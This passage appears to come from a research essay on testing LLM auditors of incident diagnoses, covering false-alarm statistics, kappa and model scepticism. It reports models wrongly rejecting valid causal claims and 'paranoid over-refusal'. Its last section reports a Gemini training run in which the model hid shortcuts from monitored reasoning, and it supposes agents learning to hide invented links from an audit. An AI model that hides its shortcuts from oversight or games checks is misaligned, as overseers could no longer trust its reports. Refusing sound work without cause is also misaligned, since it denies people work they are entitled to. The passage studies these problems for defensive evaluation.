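If an auditor wrongly flags 10% of sound links and its errors are independent, a sound explanation with forty links has a 98.5% chance of at least one false alarm. But the errors may not be independent. An auditor that misunderstands one service could wrongly flag every link involving that service, which would concentrate the false alarms in fewer explanations. In the extreme case, where the auditor flags either all the links in a sound explanation or none, only 10% of sound explanations would have a false alarm.

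In Mittal and Arike's results, solutions had a median of 13 steps, and o4-mini wrongly flagged 10.4% of single steps. If errors were independent, that rate would lead it to flag about 76% of sound 13-step solutions, but it flagged 40.4% of sound solutions when it read them whole. The comparison is rough because the two tasks differ, so it doesn't measure how errors cluster, but even 40% would be far too high for an automatic pass mark.

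One remedy is to have a second auditor review every flag. If the second auditor has the same error rates and makes independent mistakes, the false alarm rate drops from 10% to 1%. The catch rate also drops, from 80% to 64%, so about 14 of the 40 invented links now pass. Whether the second review is worthwhile depends on which does more harm, a wasted investigation or a wrong repair. Judge models tend to make the same mistakes, so the real reduction in false alarms would probably be smaller.

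Forty invented links are also too few to compare six methods. If an audit catches 32 of 40, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from about 65% to 90%. Researchers would need roughly 290 invented links per method to distinguish reliably between catch rates of 70% and 80% if each method audited different links, and probably fewer if every method audited the same ones. Links from one incident tend to resemble one another, so the trial should draw them from many incidents rather than a few long ones.

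### When agreement is less impressive than it looks

The answer key depends on human reviewers, who can disagree about which links are true. A high percentage of agreement may mean little if nearly every answer is the same. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Lu and colleagues' graphs show how much difference the correction can make. One of the two reviewers accepted 96.8% of the 500 graphs and the other 96.6%, and they agreed on 97.4%. If each had accepted graphs at random at those rates, they would both have accepted 0.968 × 0.966, or 93.5% of the graphs, and both rejected another 0.1%. Chance agreement is therefore 93.6%, and:

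> κ = (0.974 − 0.936) ÷ (1 − 0.936) = 0.59

The percentages imply that both reviewers accepted 477 graphs, both rejected 10, and they disagreed about 13. So they agreed on fewer than half of the 23 graphs that at least one of them rejected. The overall agreement of 97.4% comes almost entirely from graphs that both accepted. If each reviewer had accepted half of the graphs, the same overall agreement would have given a kappa of 0.95.

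The graphs may still be good, since most of them may have been easy to draw correctly. But kappa is unstable when rejections are this rare. If both reviewers had rejected two of the graphs they disagreed about, one that only the first had rejected and one that only the second had, kappa would have risen to 0.67.

The trial would be better if it reported the counts as well as kappa, and if the reviewers each drew some of the paths on their own before comparing them. A reviewer who sees a finished graph may accept a plausible arrow that they would never have drawn, which is the same kind of mistake the audit is supposed to catch.

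Two auditors who make the same mistakes can also have a kappa of 1. Agreement therefore measures only how consistently auditors apply the method, and their judgments have to be compared with the answer key to check whether they apply it correctly.

### Auditors who doubt too much

An auditor that rejects every causal link will catch all the invented ones, but it will also reject the valid ones. To see how likely models are to reject valid links, the trial can build on Edward Chang's *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026). Chang, who also helped design the record format discussed earlier, gave five models short cases in which someone draws a causal conclusion from observations. Fifty of the conclusions were valid. In a separate set of cases about interventions, he challenged each answer with a message such as "I suspect you are wrong, rethink".

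| Model | Rejected a valid causal claim | Abandoned a correct answer when challenged (separate cases) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 12.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 10% | 20.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40% | 75.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60% | 75.8% |

All five models rejected at least 96% of the invalid claims, so they would all have scored nearly perfectly on a test with only invalid claims. The rejection rates for valid claims are imprecise because each is based on only 50 claims. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 74%.

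An auditor that rejected 60% of valid links would be of little use. In the earlier example, it would wrongly flag 96 of the 160 links that weren't invented. Even if it caught all 40 invented links, only 29% of its flags would be correct. It would also flag at least one link in about 97% of sound four-link explanations.

These rejection rates come from ordinary questions, without an instruction to be critical. The challenges don't show what such an instruction would do, because they mostly pushed models towards accepting claims. Chang reports that, when challenged, models often endorsed flawed claims they had correctly rejected, so asking a model auditor to reconsider its verdicts could make it withdraw correct flags. Chang also warns that a prompt with too sceptical a tone can cause "paranoid over-refusal", but it is still unknown how often a critical instruction makes models reject sound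 links in a diagnosis.

The trial could measure this by running each method with two wordings, asking the auditor whether the records support a link in one and telling it to look for flaws in the other. The difference in the share of sound links rejected would show how much the critical wording increases wrongful rejections. The rates in Chang's study justify running this test, but they shouldn't be used to predict its result because the models are several generations old.

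An auditor can also avoid committing to a judgment by marking nearly every link as unsupported. GPT-5.2 was similarly noncommittal in Chang's 100 counterfactual cases, which asked what would have happened if something had been different. It answered "conditional" 92% of the time. Subtracting the false alarm rate from the catch rate gives a simple score that discourages this. The audit in the example scores 80 − 10 = 70 points, while an auditor that flags everything scores 100 − 100 = 0.

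### Agents that learn to pass

An audit that works in a trial may stop working once developers train agents to pass it. An agent rewarded for passing can earn a higher reward by checking more evidence or by writing explanations in which unsupported links are harder to notice.

Google saw a similar effect in the written reasoning of one of its models. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's reasoning as well as its solutions. It was a small run and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the detailed results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

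| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features associated with shortcuts in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking, while the solutions suggested that it was growing. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the number rose in line with the features in the solutions, it would have taken 126 by the end. The shortcuts it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. This estimate is rough because it combines two different measures, but it suggests that much of the 61% drop came from changes in vocabulary.

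In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop, although it compares only two runs. Dragan and Popa give the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The lesson probably applies to audits too, because a diagnosis is also text that an agent can adjust. An agent that loses reward for writing "leaked connections" without evidence might instead write "connections rose after the release", leaving readers to infer the same cause. It might also stop admitting when it hasn't checked something.

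Developers who want agents to invent fewer links should therefore reward something other than the audit's verdict on the text. For injected faults, they can base the reward on how well the links match the true path. They can also reward agents for inspecting evidence, as Kwok and colleagues do, though this isn't foolproof. The audit would stay useful for longer if developers left its verdicts out of training altogether.

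The trial should include a version of this test. Researchers could train one copy of an agent to pass the audit, leave another unchanged, and have both diagnose new injected faults. If the audit flags the trained copy less often, they should compare that copy's links with the true paths and its claims with its query log. If it still invents as many links as the unchanged copy, it has only learned to hide them from the audit.
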